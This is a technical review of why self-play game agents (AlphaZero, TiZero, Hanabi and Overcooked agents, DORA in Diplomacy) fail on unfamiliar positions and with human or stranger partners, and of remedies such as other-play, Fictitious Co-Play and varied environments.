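In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested AlphaZero on two sets of puzzles that chess players had collected or composed to trick computers. The Penrose set has 53 positions, and the program must judge whether each is a win, a draw or a loss. Many are fortresses, in which one side has far more material but cannot break through. In the Challenge set, the program must find a whole sequence of correct moves.

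After ordinary self-play, AlphaZero solved 4% of the Penrose set and 12% of the Challenge set, even with a million simulated continuations per position. In Penrose's original puzzle, White can draw only by moving the king to a light square. AlphaZero's network rated the position a win for White, while its search rated it a loss.

The researchers then started half of the training games from the puzzle positions, without giving AlphaZero the solutions. After this training, it solved 96% of the Penrose set and 76% of the Challenge set, and it correctly judged Penrose's puzzle to be a draw. Like KataGo with the *Igo Hatsuyoron* problem, AlphaZero had mainly lacked training on such positions.

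Some of the remaining failures came from too little exploration. A long solution is hard to discover by trial and error, because one wrong move spoils it. Starting some games partway through the solutions raised the Challenge score to 88%, and choosing early moves more randomly raised it to 94%.

The 4% and 12% scores are lower than AlphaZero could reach at full strength, because these experiments used a short training run. With full training and 100 million simulations per position, it solved 45% of the Penrose set and 30% of the Challenge set. The Penrose scores may not be strictly comparable, because the study used two different margins of error to judge whether an evaluation was correct.

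Zahavy and colleagues also tested whether a varied group of players would solve more puzzles, this time without training on the puzzles. They trained one network to act as ten players, with an extra input that selects the player. Nine of the ten earned a bonus for placing their pieces on different squares from those of the most similar teammate. The main player was rewarded only for winning. The ten players together played as many training games as AlphaZero did alone.

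The table gives the share of puzzles solved after full training. The team chose its answer using a rule based on how highly each player's search rated its own move. The last column counts a puzzle as solved if any of the ten players solved it, which requires knowing the answers.

| Puzzle set | AlphaZero | Main player | Team's chosen answer | Any team member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | 30.0% | 42.2% | 42.2% | 53.3% |
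| Penrose | 45.3% | 50.3% | 49.7% | 54.7% |
| Hard Talkchess | 66.0% | 68.4% | 77.6% | 84.2% |
| Lichess | 93.7% | 96.1% | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| Strategic Test Suite | 97.0% | 96.8% | 97.2% | 99.4% |

The clearest gain was on Hard Talkchess, a set of 200 puzzles that chess programs had found difficult. The Challenge set has only 15 puzzles, so the main player's lead of 12 percentage points there amounts to about two puzzles. Each column also comes from a single training run. Ten players get ten attempts at each puzzle, which could explain the gain. To test this, the researchers let the main player of a smaller team repeat its search with different random choices, so that it had as many attempts as the varied team. The varied team still solved more Lichess puzzles.

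Diversity helps, but even when a puzzle counted as solved if any team member solved it, the team solved far fewer Penrose and Challenge puzzles than AlphaZero did after practising on them.

### Nim and the parity rule

In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Unlike chess, Nim has a simple rule for perfect play, so researchers can check every decision an agent makes.

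The rule uses binary numbers. Take heaps of three, four and five counters:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The player to move is losing if every column of binary digits contains an even number of 1s, and can otherwise force a win. With heaps of three, four and five, the twos column is odd, so the winning move is to take two counters from the heap of three. This leaves heaps of one, four and five and makes every column even. The opponent's next move must change the binary digits of exactly one heap, so it makes at least one column odd, and the first player can always make every column even again. An empty board has no 1s in any column, so the player who keeps every column even takes the last counter.

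Parity, meaning whether a number is odd or even, is hard for neural networks to learn. Suppose every heap has either one counter or none. The player to move then wins if the number of counters is odd. If one heap is hidden, the others give no clue about who is winning, whereas a chess player who sees most of the board can usually make a good guess. Networks tend to learn from such partial clues, which parity does not offer. Self-play also produces misleading labels, because a player can win from a lost position if the opponent makes a mistake.

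In *Impartial Games* (*Machine Learning*, 2026), Bei Zhou and Søren Riis trained AlphaZero-style agents on boards with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap board started with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters. The six-heap board added a heap of 11, and the seven-heap board added heaps of 11 and 13. The table shows how often the value network correctly identified the player who was winning.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Value network's accuracy |
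|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | About 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50% |

Zhou and Riis treat 50% accuracy as guessing and 90% as good performance. However, the player to move is losing in 384 of the 3,840 five-heap positions, so a network that called every position a win would also be right 90% of the time. Unless the researchers balanced their test positions, the 90% is weak evidence that the network understood the game. Its moves are better evidence. With five heaps, the policy network found winning moves much more often than random choice would, but with seven heaps it did hardly better than random.

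Competitive results can hide weaknesses in unfamiliar positions. Zhou and Riis call an agent a champion if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an expert if it plays correctly from every position. They illustrate the difference with a board that has one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap. This leaves only heaps of one, so no later decision can affect the result. An agent could memorise that move and be unbeatable on this board without being able to tell whether an arbitrary number of single counters is odd or even.

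The five-heap agent had a similar blind spot. From the starting position, its network gave a probability of 97.9% to taking the whole heap of nine, which wins. If the opponent moves first and takes two counters from the heap of seven, the heaps are 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9. The agent could now win by taking seven counters from the heap of nine, but its network gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight, which loses. Self-play would rarely reach this position late in training, even though it is only one move from the start.

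More search did not help, because it concentrated on moves the network favoured. In more than four million simulations, it tried the winning move only about nine times.

In chess, search often corrects this kind of error. Zhou and Riis set up a chess position whose pawn moves mimic a small game of Nim. Leela Chess Zero's network assigned a probability of 50% to a losing move and 21% to the winning one, but its search found the winning move after examining three positions.

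To test whether the problem was poor coverage of positions or the network itself, Zhou and Riis repeated the five-heap training with a lookup table instead of the network. A table stores a separate entry for every position, so it cannot apply what it learned in one position to another. The table still chose moves with about 80% accuracy, roughly twice the network's figure. Self-play had therefore covered enough of this small board for an agent to learn good moves, and the network was the main obstacle. Zhou and Riis did not repeat the test with seven heaps. That board has 168 times as many positions, so poor coverage may explain part of the decline there.

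In the other experiment, Zhou and Riis kept the network but changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from certain heaps. A player who runs out of counters loses, so the best strategy is to take one at a time. The network learned this within ten rounds of training. This suggests that the network could process the board well enough, but it is weaker evidence about parity, because the new game is much easier in general. Zhou and Riis also used only one kind of network, which processes the heaps in order, although their order makes no difference in Nim. A network that ignored the order might learn faster.

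### A moved block and missing actions

*Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (Tan and Motani, 2022) makes a much smaller change to a game. Two players try to get four in a row on a 7×7 board with one square blocked. If the board fills up, the second player wins. The first player can force a win wherever the block is.

An AlphaZero agent trained for two weeks with the block in the centre won all 100 games as first player, even without search, against a program that looks two moves ahead and scores positions with a hand-written formula. When the block was moved one square diagonally, the agent lost all 100 games. It still lost all 100 with 1,000 simulations a move, ten times as many as in training. The program with the hand-written formula won all its games as first player in both versions.

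The most likely explanation is that the agent had learned to play around a block in the centre but had not learned what a block is. The network receives the block's location as a separate grid of inputs. This grid never changed during training, so the network did not need to learn how its moves should depend on the block's location.

Unlike the agent in Brick Tic-Tac-Toe, which could see the change, the poker agent in *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) is not told that an attacker has removed some of its legal actions, such as raising. The attacker learns which action to remove in each situation to maximise the agent's losses. Kujur compared this attacker with random removal in versions of Leduc poker with different numbers of cards.

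In the largest version, the agent lost an average of 0.09 chips a hand with all its actions available, 0.63 under random removal and 3.00 under learned removal. Losses under learned removal were 2.2 times those under random removal in ordinary Leduc poker, and 4.6 to 4.8 times in the bigger versions. Even when random removal affected exactly as many situations in ordinary Leduc as the attacker's learned removal, the agent lost only 1.03 chips a hand, compared with 2.32 under learned removal.

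These losses look like a severe failure to adapt, but most of them probably have another cause. In all these tests, the agents kept training while actions were missing. Kujur also compared different training schedules in ordinary Leduc:

| When actions were missing | Agent's average result per hand |
|---|---|
| Never | +0.05 |
| Only in the test | −0.58 |
| During further training and the test | −2.65 |
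| During all training, from scratch, and the test | −2.71 |

The agent trained from scratch did worst, even though it had never had the missing actions. It was playing a less favourable game against an opponent that had learned to exploit the restrictions. Only the −0.58 result measures how an unprepared agent copes, and even that includes the unavoidable loss from having fewer options. Ordinary Leduc is small enough to solve exactly, so researchers could calculate the best possible result with those actions removed and see how much of each loss was avoidable.

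Losing an action does not always hurt an agent's performance. Kujur also tested a grid game in which one player tries to reach a goal without being caught. Permanently removing the "up" move made almost no difference, because the player learned another route. Removing the most useful action at each position lowered the average score from +0.70 to −0.58.

### Searching for football situations that cause blunders

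Most games have neither a ready collection of difficult puzzles, as chess does, nor a known solution, as Nim does, for testers to use. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) therefore developed MADRID, which searches for an agent's weaknesses automatically, in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*. They applied it to TiZero, which had trained for 45 days, partly by self-play, and was then the strongest agent in Google Research Football, a simulated eleven-a-side game.

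A situation in MADRID consists of the positions of the ball and the 20 outfield players. Ideally, the search would compare TiZero with a perfect player in each situation, but no perfect player exists. The researchers used 51 reference players instead: 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three simple bots supplied with the game. For each situation, they estimated

regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

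V is the average result for the first-named team, with 1 for scoring the next goal, −1 for conceding it and 0 if neither team scores within 128 steps. A positive regret means the reference player did better against TiZero than TiZero did against itself.

MADRID starts its search with random situations. It repeatedly picks one, shifts the players and the ball slightly, and estimates the regret again. It divides the pitch into 160 areas and saves the situation with the highest regret for each combination of ball area and reference player. This keeps the search from finding the same weakness repeatedly.

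MADRID found many situations in which weaker players did better than TiZero. TiZero was often ineffective near the opponent's goal, misjudged the offside rule and sometimes scored own goals. Where an earlier version of TiZero did better, the network could probably have learned to avoid the final version's mistake, and later training may have replaced the better response.

The search shows that these weaknesses exist, but not how often they would matter in a match, because it can place players in arrangements that normal play would rarely produce. Each estimate also averages only four repetitions, so selecting the highest estimates will tend to include some that were high by chance.

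### How far varied starting positions help

Starting training games from a wider range of positions can improve coverage, but Tsai and colleagues found that the choice of positions matters. In 9×9 Go, 10×10 Othello and 11×11 Hex, agents that restarted from positions they had badly misjudged were on average 77 Elo points stronger than agents given ordinary AlphaZero training, and 89 points stronger than agents that restarted from randomly chosen earlier positions. Random restarts were therefore slightly worse on average than none. Elo ratings are based on match results, so an agent could gain 77 points and still play badly in positions that matches seldom reach.

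Zahavy and colleagues tested this more directly with chess puzzles. They trained AlphaZero from 36 of the 53 Penrose positions and tested it on the other 17. When they split the positions at random, it solved 15 of the 17 unseen positions (88%). Many of the unseen positions were variations of training positions, with a piece added or removed. The researchers then held out Penrose's original puzzle and all its variations, keeping the same 36/17 split, and AlphaZero solved only two. Training helped with variations of positions it had seen, but very little with a new family of positions. Similarly, adding attack positions to KataGo's training stopped old attacks but not new ones.

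The results from Brick Tic-Tac-Toe are more encouraging. Tan and Motani trained more agents with the block in two or three places, then tested them with the block on each of the 49 squares. The table shows how often they won when they moved first.

| Block positions in training | 100 simulations a move | 1,000 simulations a move |
|---|---|---|
| One | 28.4% | 74.3% |
| Two | 62.4% | 84.7% |
| Three | 90.4% | 98.6% |

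The agents also trained on mirror images of their games, so three block positions covered at least seven squares. With 100 simulations, the agent trained on three positions must have won at least 88% of games with the block on an unfamiliar square, even if it won every game with the block on a familiar one. A block works the same way on any square, and the network learned most of this from a few examples. A fortress in chess may depend on the exact placement of several pieces, which could be why AlphaZero learned so little about one family from practising with another.

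Random variation can also miss the cases that matter most. Kujur tried to protect poker agents by training them with randomly missing actions. One version reduced the average loss under learned removal from 2.45 to 1.82 chips a hand, although the margins of error overlap. Another made no clear difference. MADRID could supply more targeted training situations, but Samvelyan and colleagues used it to diagnose TiZero rather than retrain it.

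In Nim, varied starting positions would probably help less, at least with five heaps, because self-play already covered much of the board and the network was still failing to learn the rule from those examples.

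## Conventions: why skill with copies fails with human partners

In a competitive game, an agent usually gains when the other player makes a mistake, but in a cooperative game it loses. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive one, the agent chooses a branch where it expects 3 points, but the human replies badly and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative one, the agent chooses a branch that should earn both players 8 points, but the human replies badly and they get 1.

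Cooperation can also fail when neither player makes a mistake. A convention is an arbitrary choice among equally good ways to coordinate, such as driving on the left or on the right, and it works only if everyone shares it. Copies of one agent share all their conventions, but agents from separate training runs may have learned different ones. In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium strategies taken from different equilibria still form an equilibrium when paired, but strategies that follow different conventions can fail to coordinate.

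Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well with a new partner at the first meeting. The usual test is cross-play, which pairs separately trained agents. It is easy to run because it needs no human players. Agents that cannot work with others trained by the same method are also unlikely to work with people.

### The lever game and other-play

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple game to explain the problem. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

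Ordinary self-play settles on one of the nine 1-point levers and never on the 0.9 lever, because a pair of copies can always earn 1. Nothing distinguishes the nine levers from each other, so a separate training run is equally likely to settle on any of them. Two agents from separate runs therefore match about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They would do far better if both chose the 0.9 lever, the only one that strangers can pick out from its payoff.

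Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, changes what the agent maximises. Let J(π¹, π²) be the average score of a pair of policies. Self-play maximises J itself, while other-play maximises

E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

Here φ is a symmetry, a relabelling of the game's states, actions and observations that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine 1-point levers is a symmetry. The agent still trains with a copy of itself, but each player sees the game under its own random relabelling, so the two cannot agree on an arbitrary label.

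Suppose an agent chooses the 0.9 lever with probability q and otherwise chooses a 1-point lever. Its other-play score is

0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9

The first term covers the case where both players choose the 0.9 lever. The second covers the case where both choose a 1-point lever, and with random relabelling their choices match one time in nine. The score is highest at q = 1. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, other-play agents earned 0.9 both in training and with strangers. Self-play agents earned 1 in training but failed to coordinate with strangers.

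Symmetry can also make an easy game hard. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) made the payoffs symmetric in Tiny Hanabi, a toy card game, to add a coordination problem.

Other-play depends on strong assumptions. Hu and colleagues prove that it is the best training method for two designers to agree on, but the proof assumes that both designers use it and that the game has no shared labels. People use labels all the time. If the levers stood in a row, many people would probably pull the first one, and other-play would ignore that clue. The designer also has to supply the list of symmetries. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding them is computationally hard, although *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn approximate ones.

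### Secret signals in Hanabi

In Hanabi, players work together to build five stacks, one for each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5. A perfect score is 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own. A hint points out all of the partner's cards of one colour or one number, and hints are limited. Three wrong plays end the game.

Hints reveal so little that players benefit from giving them extra meanings. One of Hu and colleagues' self-play agents hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

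Hanabi's symmetries are the 120 ways to rearrange its five colours, as *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) explains. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods, using several network designs. Some agents also had to predict whether each of their cards was safe to play or discard.

| Training method | Average score with training partner | Average score in cross-play |
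|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with training partners are almost identical, so they don't predict the differences in cross-play. By the earlier formula for proportional loss, plain self-play agents lost 89% of their score when paired with strangers, and agents with both additions lost 8%.

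Card prediction raised cross-play scores more than other-play did, although it has nothing to do with symmetry. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on what hints literally reveal. Other-play does not remove every convention. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a signal that stays the same however the colours are rearranged.

Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two agents. The members averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a strong self-play agent. For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 for pairs of people on a Hanabi website, though the website players may have been more experienced.

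The self-play agent averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. This was more than twice its score with people, so the cross-play results did not show most of its difficulty playing with people.

### Overcooked with human partners

Carroll and colleagues studied the same problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. They used five kitchen layouts, some cramped and some requiring the cooks to pass items over a counter.

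The researchers compared agents trained by self-play, in a population of other learning agents, or with a model that had learned to imitate recordings of people playing together. A second such model, fitted to different recordings, stood in for a human partner in the tests.

The self-play and population agents scored very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the stand-in. The stand-in was a weaker player than a trained agent, but that explains only part of the drop, because an agent trained directly with the stand-in scored much higher with it. Agents trained with the other human model came closer to that score.

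Next, 60 people recruited online each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model did better than the other two types in three kitchens, and about as well as the better of them in the other two kitchens. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suggest this was because people learned to work around the agents' habits, which the stand-in could not do.

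Some of these habits were easy to see. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one, and waited there for the human to collect a soup while the human was filling the bottom pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they relied on traffic moving in one direction for each part of the task, and kept colliding with human partners until the humans gave way.

These examples could be clashes of convention, but the agents may also have been in situations they had never practised. Training with an erratic human model could have helped simply by exposing them to a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but did not rule it out. One reason for their doubt was that a planning program, which can calculate a move from any position, also did badly with the stand-in.

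### Separating conventions from missing experience

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate the two causes. It begins with a game that looks like a test of conventions. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button can light one of two bulbs, an even-numbered one for one animal and an odd-numbered one for the other. Bob sees the lit bulb and guesses the animal.

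Bob can always guess correctly, whichever button Alice prefers. Yet self-play agents failed with unfamiliar partners, because each Bob had learned only about the buttons his own Alice pressed. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner. Since the game required no shared convention, the failures came entirely from poor state coverage.

Gessler and colleagues trained ten Overcooked agents by ordinary self-play and another ten by self-play from a wider range of starting states. To collect these states, they paired the agents with one another and saved every tenth state of the resulting games. Each agent then continued in self-play from the saved states, and the researchers repeated the process ten times. The agents never trained with one another, so they could not develop shared conventions directly. Both groups trained for the same number of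 steps.

The table shows average scores. The gap is the score with copies minus the score in cross-play, and small discrepancies come from rounding.

| Kitchen | Cross-play, ordinary | Gap, ordinary | Cross-play, wider starts | Gap, wider starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 257 | 2 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 0 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 118 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 61 | 193 | 8 |
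| Counter Circuit | 59 | 104 | 140 | 44 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that the failures are largely due to poor state coverage. That describes Forced Coordination well, but across the five kitchens the wider starts removed a little over half of the total gap, and in Coordination Ring most of the gap remained. The rest could come from clashing conventions or from situations that the saved states did not cover. The saved states also came from games between the agents that later met in the test, so this method can help diagnose a failure but does not prepare an agent to meet a real stranger.

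The experiment also did not include people. When Gessler and colleagues tried Carroll and colleagues' online demonstration, its agents got stuck even in Cramped Room if the human put plates on several counters. Cross-play in that kitchen showed almost no gap, presumably because the trained agents all moved similarly and none of them spread plates across the counters.

The team then designed kitchens that do require communication. Each agent sees only nearby squares, and in many of the kitchens only one can see which recipe to cook. In one kitchen, that agent can press a button that shows the recipe to its partner, for a small penalty. A stranger could understand this, but self-play favours signals that carry no penalty, such as leaving an ingredient on the middle counter. Self-play agents averaged 154 points with copies and −55 with strangers. Scores can be negative because wrong dishes lose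 points. Wider starts raised the score with strangers to −17, and other-play raised it to 4.

State coverage mattered more in another kitchen, where one cook's choice of ingredient shows the other what to make. Training from a wider range of starting states raised the average score with unfamiliar partners from 36 to 112, while other-play reached only 47.

The hardest kitchens have no button, and the only feedback is whether a delivery was correct. No fixed set of signals works with every stranger, so the two agents have to agree on one during the game. In these kitchens, none of the methods tested, including training against a population of self-play agents, averaged more than 23 points with strangers.

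### Incompatible equilibria in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. It is zero-sum overall, but players have to form temporary alliances to make progress. In the no-press version, players cannot talk, so they can coordinate only through the orders they give their units.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play without human games. They started with a two-player version, France against Austria. DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it first, and averaged 78% of the points after a correction for luck. An adversary trained against DORA still won 86% of its games, even when DORA used its strongest search.

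One copy of an agent played against six copies of another, so if the agents were equally strong, each player would average one-seventh of the points, or 14.3%. SearchBot and DipNet are earlier agents built on human games, and SearchBot is the stronger.

| One copy of | Among six copies of | Average score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
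| DORA | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did better than average among copies of DipNet, but slightly worse than average among copies of SearchBot. SearchBot did far worse among copies of DORA. A difference in strength cannot explain why each agent did worse than average among copies of the other. It also cannot explain the last two rows, where both agents learned by the same method.

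Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to Diplomacy's many incompatible equilibria. For two players to attack together, one must order a unit to move and the other must order a unit to support exactly that move. Several plans may be equally good, but a player who follows a different plan from everyone else will achieve little. Six copies of DORA agree on a plan that the outsider does not know.

Results from another agent support this explanation. The team trained it by a similar method, but started from networks that had learned from human games. It averaged 36.3% among six SearchBots but only 3.2% among six copies of DORA. The starting point of training therefore seems to influence which equilibrium an agent reaches, and some equilibria suit human-like players much better than others.

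The evidence is indirect, because nobody can check whether agents have reached an equilibrium in a game this large. Unfamiliar positions may also have contributed to the lone agents' poor results, a possibility Bakhtin and colleagues did not test. Still, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, which introduced a later agent called Diplodocus, also concludes that self-play alone is not enough when an agent must cooperate with people.

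### Fairness in the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder, and both get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), people typically offer 40–50%, and about half of responders reject offers below 20%. A purely self-interested responder would accept any positive amount, so a purely self-interested proposer would offer as little as possible.

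An agent that learned only from self-interested copies could therefore do badly with people, even judged only by the money it earns. Suppose it offers 10%, which was correct in training because the copy always accepted. If half of human responders refuse, it earns 45% of the money on average, whereas an offer of 40% would earn it 60% if everyone accepted.

Self-play does not always lead to low offers. In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulated two agents that took turns as proposer and responder. The agents learned by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's long-term value. In the main experiment, each agent could offer or demand 30%, 50% or 80%.

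Agents that gave little weight to future rewards, or quickly overwrote what they had learned, mostly settled on 30%, while agents that valued future rewards and kept more of their past experience mostly settled on equal splits. A far-sighted responder can gain by refusing a low offer if the refusal leads the proposer to offer more in later rounds.

With far-sighted agents, equal splits also became less common as the low offer increased. They were almost universal when the low offer was 10%, made up about 80% of choices at 25%, and were about as common as low offers at 45%.

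Zheng and colleagues argue that learning of this kind is enough to explain human fairness. But their agents played repeatedly with the same partner, while many people also reject unfair offers from strangers they will never meet again, when refusing can only cost them money. Fairness here also depended on the learning settings and the available offers, which matters more for an agent that has to deal with people. Self-play may happen to produce the human norm, but the training gives the agent no information about what that norm is.

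Starting from human data may help agents trained by self-play do better with people. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) reports that language models, which had already learned a great deal from human text, scored 2.5 to 6 times as high with people after self-play as before it, in both cooperative and competitive games.

### A good score does not make a good partner

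People may dislike an agent that helps them score well. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), 29 people played three games with an other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules based on common human conventions. The players did not know which agent was which.

Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly, but the players clearly preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and found it easier to understand. Experienced players rated the other-play agent much lower than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. One experienced player scored a total of 70 points with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot, but still strongly preferred SmartBot. Another complained about the other-play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

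A larger study only partly confirmed this. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people each play with two of eight agents, and this time participants rated SmartBot and the other-play agent similarly for teamwork. The difference may be because the earlier group included many experienced Hanabi players, who had disliked the other-play agent most.

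The larger study also found that a team's score only weakly predicted the human's rating of the agent. The correlation was 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match, after excluding an agent that moved at random. An agent's average score with unrelated AI partners did not correlate significantly with its rating. The other-play agent had the highest average with such partners, but people rated it low.

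People gave some of their highest ratings to agents trained by off-belief learning, so people can like a learned partner at least as much as a hand-written one. The simplest of these agents interprets hints only by what they reveal about the cards, without assuming any convention. Each more advanced version assumes that its partner plays like the version before it. These agents also scored very well when paired with copies of themselves.

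Players seem to have been especially sensitive to obvious blunders. They could press a button whenever a partner's move looked questionable. In 43% of the cases where they flagged a card the agent had played, the information available to the agent already showed that the card was unplayable. Such moves made up at most about 1% of moves in games between AI agents, so they would hardly affect an average score. The study did not test whether removing these blunders would raise the ratings, and the agents differed in many other ways.

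## Varying partners, varying environments and adding human data

Researchers have tried three main remedies for agents that cooperate well with their own copies but badly with people. Training with varied partners should help if the agent has encountered too few styles of play. Training in varied environments should help if it has learned a routine for one setting instead of learning the task. Human data should help if the agent needs to know which conventions people use.

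### Partners at different levels of skill

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested training with varied partners in Overcooked. In the first stage of their two-stage method, Fictitious Co-Play, they trained 32 agents separately by ordinary self-play, each from different random weights, so that the agents could develop different conventions. They kept three checkpoints (saved versions) from each run: the untrained network, the final version, and one that scored about half as much as the final version.

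In the second stage, they froze these 96 partners and trained a new agent with a randomly chosen one in each episode. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to do all the adapting. Its network included a memory, which let it adjust to what its partner had done so far in the episode.

The old checkpoints stand in for less skilled people. A half-trained agent can make soup, but slowly and with mistakes, and an untrained one mostly gets in the way. An agent that trains only with experts gets little practice working around such partners. Using checkpoints requires no extra training, because they are saved while the experts are being trained.

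Strouse and colleagues tested how much the checkpoints mattered by training another agent with only the 32 final versions. When paired with a program that imitated human play, this agent's team delivered 4.7 soups per episode, compared with 10.6 for the full method. With an untrained partner, the figures were 1.0 and 8.6, although that test favoured the full method, which had practised with untrained partners. Adding training runs helped less than including checkpoints. Deliveries with the imitation program rose from 8.4 with four runs to 10.6 with 32, and only to 10.8 with 128.

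They then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with a variety of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soups on average, ahead of teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a population that had trained together, and an agent trained by Carroll and colleagues' method of using a human imitator as the partner. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent, though its lead over the agent trained with a human imitator was barely significant. In kitchens with two pots, the Fictitious Co-Play agent used both about equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

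This is weak evidence that partner variety beats human data in general, because the imitator had learned from only half of 25 recorded games. It is also unclear why the method works. The agent trained with 32 final versions had encountered up to 32 sets of conventions and still did badly with the human imitator, so variety in conventions was not enough. Unskilled partners leave objects in odd places and block passages, so they may help mainly by exposing the agent to a wider range of states.

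*Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) still uses checkpoints to vary its partners' skill, and *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that training with varied, suboptimal partners also helps in games with real people.

### One agent in many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues varied the environment instead in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025). Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation, trains a single agent by self-play but gives it a new layout in every episode. A routine tied to particular squares stops working when the layout changes, so the agent has to learn something more general.

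The first experiment used a small game in which two players score by standing on different green squares. On a fixed layout, self-play can settle on a convention, such as one player always going up and the other always going down. An agent trained on random layouts scored 0.931 with new partners on a new layout, close to the 0.955 of an ideal player.

The researchers then added two pink squares, so that the players could score on either the green pair or the pink pair. The agent's score with strangers fell to 0.404, still above Fictitious Co-Play's 0.251. Varying the layout discourages conventions about places, but not about features that stay the same in every layout, such as the choice between green and pink. This is one likely reason for the drop, because one training run can settle on green and another on pink.

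For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, places the pots, onions, plates and serving points at random, and sometimes rotates the result. An agent trained on the generated kitchens, with the five standard ones excluded, still did better with unfamiliar partners in the standard kitchens, on average, than Fictitious Co-Play agents trained in those kitchens.

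The Fictitious Co-Play agents scored zero in 100 other new kitchens, as did agents trained by E3T, a form of self-play in which the partner sometimes acts at random and the agent learns to predict the partner's moves. Each of these agents had trained in only one kitchen, like the tic-tac-toe agent that had only seen a block in the centre. The new kitchens were fairly similar to the training kitchens, with the same walls, recipe and rules.

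Eighty people then played with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. The Cross-Environment Cooperation agent scored higher with them than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T. But people rated it as more adaptive and less frustrating than E3T, and it collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that adapts to its partner loses points when the partner plays badly.

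Training the agent for a further 100 million steps in one standard kitchen improved its play there with new partners but lowered its score in the 100 generated kitchens.

### Varying both at once

The methods differ in what they average over. Let S(π, p, m) be the average score of agent π with partner p in layout m, and let m₀ be a single fixed layout.

| Method | Quantity that training maximises |
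|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | S(π, π, m₀) |
| Fictitious Co-Play | average of S(π, p, m₀) over partners p |
| Cross-Environment Cooperation | average of S(π, π, m) over layouts m |
| Cross-Environment Co-Play | average of S(π, p, m) over partners p and layouts m |

Jha and colleagues tried to combine the two kinds of variety by adding E3T's randomly acting partner to training in generated kitchens, but the average score with unfamiliar partners in the standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They suspected the combination needed a larger network and longer training.

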